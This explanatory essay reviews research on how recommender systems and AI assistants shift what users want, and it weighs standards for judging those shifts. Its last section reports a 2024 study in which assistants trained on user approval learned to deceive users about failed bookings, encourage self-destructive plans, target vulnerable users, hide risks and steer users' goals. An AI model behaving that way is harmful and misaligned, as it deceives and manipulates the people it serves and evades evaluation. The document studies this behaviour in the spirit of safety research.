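They also describe a feedback loop on the user's side. A recommendation leads a user to watch a film, watching it makes her less uncertain about similar films, and she becomes more likely to choose those later. The original recommendation may therefore influence her later choices even if the site never recommends the similar films. Retraining the algorithm on a corrected log wouldn't remove this influence, because it wouldn't change what she knows.

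### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A larger experiment concerned political opinions. In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users in the United States to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

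Among people who started with the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm increased engagement and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who didn't. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions followed a normal distribution, that would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't measurably change.

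Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions, even though that part of the experiment had about three times as many people.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer from news organisations. After seven weeks, 11.7% of the people who had turned the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. These follows would still affect what they saw if they switched back to the chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this estimate comes from a small group who let the researchers record their feeds.

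X records follows, and they look like preferences. In this experiment, the algorithm caused some of the follows, which then gave it more evidence that these users wanted political content. The users may have discovered accounts that suited opinions they already held, or the accounts may have changed their opinions. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and nobody tested whether users had come to value different things.

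Whether the effects outlast the algorithm is also less certain than the result suggests. Gauthier and colleagues infer that they do from existing users, who had been on the algorithmic feed before the study and whose opinions and follows didn't change when they left it. They didn't turn the algorithm off again for the people who had just turned it on and survey them months later. The algorithm may have had a lasting influence on the existing users before the study. Or it may never have influenced them much, because people who keep the default feed differ from people who choose a chronological one. Age, education and other measured characteristics didn't explain the difference, but the researchers acknowledge that personality might.

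### Small effects on attitudes and lasting effects on exposure

The results from X seem to conflict with earlier research. Gauthier and colleagues summarise a large study during the 2020 US election in which researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. Studies of YouTube's algorithm have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of what they already agree with. This finding is mainly about what people see, so it doesn't settle whether that content affects them.

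The Meta experiment turned an established algorithm off, and its result matches what happened when users did the same on X. Such a test can miss a large influence. Suppose an algorithm leads a user to follow one extra account a week. After two years she follows about 100 accounts that she wouldn't have found without it. Researchers then turn it off for seven weeks. She gains seven fewer accounts but keeps the 100. If her opinions depend on everything she reads, they may hardly change during the test, even if the 100 accounts had already changed them a great deal. They may also hardly change because none of the accounts ever affected them, and researchers couldn't tell the two cases apart from the test result.

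A change in what a user sees can also last more easily than a change in her opinions. She can follow an account with one click, and its posts then keep arriving until she unfollows it. But her opinion on a war also depends on her friends, her other news sources and the events themselves. A system can therefore have a lasting effect on what she sees and only a small effect on what she thinks.

Averages can also hide larger effects on a few people. On X, turning the algorithm on led about four more people in every hundred to follow a conservative account. For most of the other 96, it didn't change whether they followed one, so even a large change in what those four read would barely affect the average.

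Other experiments show that feeds affect attitudes under some conditions. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people who stopped using Facebook altogether for a period in 2018 became less polarised, perhaps because they lost contact with the accounts as well as the algorithm. In another study, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, which changed those users' feelings about the other party. Because the researchers designed that ranking themselves, the study shows that a feed can have this effect, but not whether X's own ranking does.

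To measure accumulated influence, an experiment would have to start with people the algorithm hadn't yet affected and follow them for years. In the X study, three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed at the start, and some of the others may have used it in the past.

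## What a system should aim for when it can change what users want

A designer who could measure a system's influence perfectly would still have to decide how much influence to allow, and in which direction. Most recommenders are designed to score high on something like satisfaction. A system can raise that score by learning what a user likes and giving her more of it, or by changing what she likes into something that earns higher scores.

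Suppose an evening of pop is worth 6 to a listener on a ten-point scale and an evening of jazz is worth 4. She has judged jazz correctly, unlike the listener who gave up on it after one dull record. If a service plays her jazz for ten evenings anyway, her preferences shift, and from then on a jazz evening is worth 8 to her. She loses 20 points over those ten evenings compared with pop, then gains 2 on every later evening. A service that adds up her ratings therefore gets a higher total by changing her taste only if it counts more than twenty evenings.

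The change seems harmless here, but the service would make the same calculation whatever taste it was leading her towards. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes earn a system more than others. The catalogue may contain more content for them, and people with a strong preference for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild preferences. Neither reason depends on whether the user is better off.

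### When liking something makes her like it more

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a simple rule for how tastes change. As in Rafieian and Zuo's model, a user's enjoyment of an item is a weighted sum of its attributes. Her taste p lists the weights and the item q lists the attributes. Both have length 1, so her rating, p·q, runs from −1 to 1. After she consumes the item, her taste becomes

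p + η × (p·q) × q

rescaled to length 1. The number η measures how easily she is swayed.

For example, let the two attributes be jazz and pop, let her taste be (0.6, 0.8), and let η be 0.5. The service plays a pure jazz record, (1, 0), which she rates 0.6. Her taste moves to (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6, 0.8), or (0.9, 0.8), and rescaling gives about (0.75, 0.66). She would now rate the record 0.75, and after five plays, 0.98. If she had started with a jazz score of −0.6, the record would have moved that score to −0.75. In this model, people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike, so it can't describe the opera listener who came to enjoy what used to irritate her.

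If recommending an item a user likes makes her like it more, a recommender can get high ratings with almost no skill. It only has to find one item she likes a little and keep recommending it. If it always recommends the item in the catalogue closest to each user's taste, users whose tastes differed slightly end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*.

They therefore propose that the system should instead aim to keep her taste close to where it started. Always recommending the closest item fails at this, because unless that item matches her taste exactly, she drifts towards it and stays there. Their method draws items at random from a fixed mix, with probabilities chosen so that the items' pulls on her taste balance at its starting point. This requires her original taste to be the dominant eigenvector of the average of q qᵀ over the mix, where q is an item's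 vector.

Some mixes that look balanced don't keep her tastes balanced. Suppose she likes jazz and pop equally, and the service plays pure jazz half the time and pure pop the other half. A chance run of jazz leaves her leaning towards jazz. Pop is now further from her taste, which strengthens its pull, but she also enjoys it less, which weakens that pull. The two effects cancel, so nothing brings her back. If the service instead plays two kinds of fusion, one mostly jazz (0.97, 0.26) and one mostly pop (0.26, 0.97), she likes both enough that the more distant one pulls harder, so the mix tends to return her to the middle when she drifts.

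The method needs a catalogue with suitable items on different sides of her taste. Its main guarantee also requires that she like every item in the mix and that no two items point in opposing directions. She must also become harder to sway as she consumes more, or new items will keep shifting her taste and it will never settle. If these conditions hold and the system knows her original taste, the total shortfall from perfect stability grows only logarithmically with high probability. Dean and Morgenstern also examine when a system can infer her original taste from her ratings. This is difficult because every item it shows her changes the taste that her ratings reflect.

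A system that succeeded in keeping users' tastes stable would keep our first listener at 4 for jazz for the rest of her life. Someone who joined with narrow or unhappy tastes would keep those too. Stability protects users from the system, but it also prevents the system from introducing them to anything that would change their tastes.

### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method allows some shifts and discourages others. It assumes that the designer knows roughly how preferences lead to choices, but not how preferences change. It has four steps:

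1. The designer trains a neural network on logs of what users saw and what they picked. The network estimates each user's next preferences, and the designer checks the estimate against the user's next choice.
2. The designer uses the network to simulate users under a new recommender that nobody has deployed yet. Each simulated choice joins the user's history, and the network predicts from there.
3. The designer picks reference preferences that seem safe. Carroll and colleagues use two: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would develop if recommendations were random, which stand in for having no recommender.
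4. The designer trains the new recommender on engagement as measured by the user's current preferences and by both references. If it leads her to items that only her changed preferences would favour, it loses points.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could inspect. The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, which drifted towards what the user expected to be offered. Users chose more predictably in certain regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their tastes there. In the main test, the researchers gave the recommender full knowledge of how the users worked.

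| Recommender | Score by the preferences it induced | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at the long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Aims at the next choice, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Aims at the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

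The long-term recommender without the penalty scores highest in the first column, but what its users consumed was worth nothing by the preferences they started with. The penalty lowers the first score from 7.49 to 5.28 and raises the second from −0.08 to 6.21. The first row shows that a recommender can shift tastes even if it never plans beyond the next choice.

The penalised recommender was trained to do well on all three columns, so its high total shows that the training worked, not that the total measures what is good for users. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, which real settings may not do.

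When the researchers had to learn the user model from logs, the penalty still worked, and the estimated totals ranked the recommenders in the right order. But the learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender served users' initial preferences, giving it a score of 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. A company that checked its product with such a model could therefore underestimate how much it was changing users' preferences.

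The method can also discourage a service from teaching users what they like. It defines a user's "preferences" as whatever explains her current choices, which includes her beliefs. If a listener has misjudged how much she likes jazz and a service corrects her mistake, her choices change and the method records a shift. It then penalizes that shift unless the references include the same discovery.

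### Two changes with the same numbers

Now compare the listener whose taste changed with a viewer who usually watches one film and goes to bed. An evening like that is worth 6 to her, and an evening of autoplay until two in the morning is worth 4. After ten such evenings she watches compulsively, and if someone asks, she rates them 8. Over thirty evenings, the two cases add up identically:

| Preferences used for scoring | Pop, or one film | Jazz, or autoplay |
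|---|---|---|
| Initial | 180 | 120 |
| Those she has at the time | 180 | 200 |
| Final | 180 | 240 |

Most people would welcome the jazz and object to the autoplay. A formula that uses only these numbers can't reflect that difference, because the numbers are the same in both cases.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make this argument with another pair of examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it does, she is glad and wants more nudges. The researchers give both stories the same mathematical structure. Showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over time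 will convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent a system from influencing what users want. It rules out influence whose benefits come much later, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it counts the immediate click but not the user's later loss of trust.

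A designer therefore has to decide whether to rely on the user's evaluation at the start, now or later, or on that of the person she might have become. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the system's best option. Most of the disagreement is about which of four standards to use.

| Standard | Listener who comes to love jazz | Viewer who comes to watch compulsively |
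|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | Rejects the jazz | Rejects the autoplay, if someone recorded her preferences before the habit formed |
| Those she would have had without the system | Rejects the jazz, unless she would probably have come to love it anyway | Rejects the autoplay, unless she would probably have formed the habit anyway |
| Those she would hold if well informed | Supports the jazz if she had misjudged it, but is unclear if her taste changed | Probably rejects the autoplay |
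| Those she endorses later | Supports the jazz | Rejects the autoplay only if she comes to regret it |

### What she wanted at the start

Designers like the idea of a system that serves users' initial preferences because it seems to gain nothing by changing them. But these are just the preferences users have when someone measures them, and another system may already have shaped them. If a viewer joins a new service after another one has got her used to autoplay, her initial preferences favour autoplay. The new service will then keep her watching even if she later tries to stop, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Measuring her preferences again every month may not help, because by then she may ask for more of what the service already gives her.

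Aiming to satisfy someone's initial preferences can even change those preferences. In an example the researchers adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there despite his misery, because his earlier self would have approved.

One argument for favouring initial preferences is that people sometimes want their earlier decisions to bind them. The 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. The assistant must then either override what she wants now or make her original instruction useless. The viewer might similarly ask her service to stop at eleven. An explicit request of this kind seems a better reason to favour an earlier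 preference than the fact that it came first.

### What she would have wanted without the system

This standard lets tastes develop, as long as the system isn't the cause. In Carroll and colleagues' formal version, the designer weights each set of preferences by the chance that the user would have held it without the system. If the listener had a 25% chance of coming to love jazz on her own, a jazz evening counts as 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8, or 5. Pop counts as 6, so the service plays pop. It would switch to jazz only if her chance of coming to love it on her own were above 50%.

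One standard accepts a change in a user's preferences if it would probably have happened without the system. This allows a service to give a viewer a habit she would probably have picked up from another service, and it treats the influence of advertisers and rival platforms as acceptable. Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Constructive Alignment*, drawing on research in psychology and economics to argue that people always form their preferences through interaction with tools, media and other people. If they are right, designers have no neutral course of development to use as a baseline.

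The standard is also hard to apply. Random recommendations are a poor stand-in for having no system, since a week of random music could put someone off a whole genre. Withholding recommendations from time to time shows only what users want after the system has influenced them.

A stricter version forbids any departure from how a user's preferences would have developed without the system. In most of the 2024 paper's examples, the system can satisfy this version only by doing nothing.

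### What she would want if she knew more

This standard is the most attractive one for a user who has misjudged her options. The listener who expects 4 from jazz but would get 8 wants the jazz once she has the correct belief. A system also gets no credit under this standard for misleading her, because false beliefs don't count.

A user's informed preference is a less helpful guide when her taste really would change. The listener who gets 4 from jazz tonight isn't missing any information about tonight. If the service told her that ten mildly dull evenings would give her a new pleasure, she might agree to them or say she is happy with pop. Both answers are reasonable, and knowing more doesn't settle which one she should give. The viewer would probably refuse autoplay if she knew what it would do to her sleep. But a habitual user may know this already and watch anyway, so a system that infers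 her informed preference from her choices will get it wrong.

Philosophers have tried to describe the person whose judgement should count. Roderick Firth's ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. According to Carroll and colleagues, nobody can put a real user in such a state and ask what she wants, and researchers can't reliably infer it from the imperfect answers she gives now. They add that favouring one set of preferences is acceptable if it leads to good results, but that choosing the set requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the mathematics.

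*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends aiming for informed preferences where possible. It presents this as only part of the answer, because preferences also change when people's values do. It argues that people's preferences derive from their values and reasons, so a designer can't treat those preferences as the final authority on what is good for them.

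### What she endorses afterwards

The listener is glad that the service introduced her to jazz, and it seems odd to dismiss this, since people often understand their interests better in hindsight. But a system that can change what she wants may also be able to change what she approves of.

In a second version of Alice's story, her assistant learns that calming her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and approves of how the assistant treated her. The 2024 paper concludes that scoring everything by her final preferences gives a system even more freedom to manipulate her than scoring her satisfaction along the way, because her earlier objections no longer count. The paper also notes that the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements resembles this standard, since people judge a response after reading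 it.

One possible fix is to count a user's approval of a change in what she wants only if she would still approve after learning how the change came about. The listener probably would, but the viewer might not if she learned that the service had timed each new episode to keep her from switching off. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar but broader test. Besides later endorsement, they require that influence leave a person's values coherent and grounded in fact, stay within limits on manipulation, and preserve her ability to act when the future is uncertain.

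These requirements fit our intuitions about the two cases better than any single standard does, but a designer would still need a test for manipulation, which is the hardest part. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people about their preferences helps shape those preferences, so even the question "are you glad this happened?" can influence the answer. They distinguish several layers of preference, from momentary wants to long-term commitments and values. The viewer may endorse autoplay at midnight but reject it as a regular habit, so a designer has to decide which layer of preference to ask about.

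*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same problem for systems that learn someone's moral judgements. The system should follow her if her answers change because she has thought about the information more carefully, but treat random variation as noise. The two can look alike in the data, so the designer has to find out why her answers changed.

### Satisfying every version of the user

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing between the standards. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as having no system according to every set of preferences the user could come to hold. Among these policies, the designer picks one for which any alternative that is better by some of those preferences is worse by others.

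The comparison is between totals, so a better evening can make up for a worse one. Suppose the listener would play pop worth 6 every evening without the service, and the service can find her pop worth 7. Over thirty evenings, it could play her jazz on ten and the better pop on twenty. By her initial preferences, this is worth 10 × 4 + 20 × 7, or 180, the same as she would have had without the service. By her later preferences, it is worth 220. The service can therefore introduce her to jazz, as long as the better pop makes up for what the jazz evenings lose by her initial preferences.

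Unfortunately, the video service could make up for ten autoplay nights in the same way. The rule limits how much harm a system can do, as judged by any one set of preferences, but it doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. It is also very restrictive. For Bob and Diana, the only policy it allows is to do nothing, which protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch.

The researchers don't expect a formula to settle which version of a person a system should serve. They point out that people help each other through changes of mind all the time, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of this. A designer could also work without one, using different standards for different risks. If a service recommends jazz to someone who turns out not to like it, she has a few dull evenings, so her later approval may be a good enough standard. Autoplay and gambling can change her in ways that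 weaken her ability to object, so limits she set beforehand seem safer to rely on.

### Assistants that learn from approval

A recommender influences people through what it shows them, but a conversational assistant can also argue, reassure and leave things out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train such an assistant on its users' approval. They had a safety-trained language model talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then retrained the model on this feedback and repeated the process.

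The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The assistant learned to encourage self-destructive plans when users wanted encouragement, to claim that failed bookings had gone through, and to agree with extreme political views.

When only 2% of the users in the emotional-support conversations rewarded harmful answers, the assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave appropriate answers to nearly everyone else. Its harmful answers to the 2% would barely affect an average over all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no significant change either.

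The advice conversations most resemble the situation of a user who is still learning, because these users hadn't decided what they wanted. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, which made users more likely to take it. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who took the risk enjoyed it in the short term and then rated the assistant more highly, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. But if some real users did respond this way, training an assistant on their ratings would reward it for keeping them from learning what they needed to know.

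Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations it changed the form of the harm. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of the trip, since it could satisfy people either by giving them what they wanted or by changing what they wanted.

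The study has no human users, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. It shows what an assistant can learn to say, but not whether real people's goals would change or stay changed. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour much. They cite a separate study in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That result concerns people's beliefs more than their values.

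An assistant that earns points for every task and adds them up has an incentive to steer users toward tasks that are easy to complete. To remove this incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having the assistant compare outcomes only within a given sequence of requests. It would rank a good booking above a bad one, but it would not rank a user who wants to travel above or below one who has decided to stay at home. It would therefore gain nothing by talking a user out of a trip. The researchers say it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale.

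They also propose judging an assistant by the norms of its role, as people judge a doctor or a teacher, rather than by how well it matches one person's preferences. This would help most with users who haven't yet formed a preference. If someone can't decide between two careers, an assistant that has already ranked them for her may steer her towards the higher-ranked one. A good adviser would tell her what she doesn't know about each, suggest ways to try them, and leave the ranking to her.
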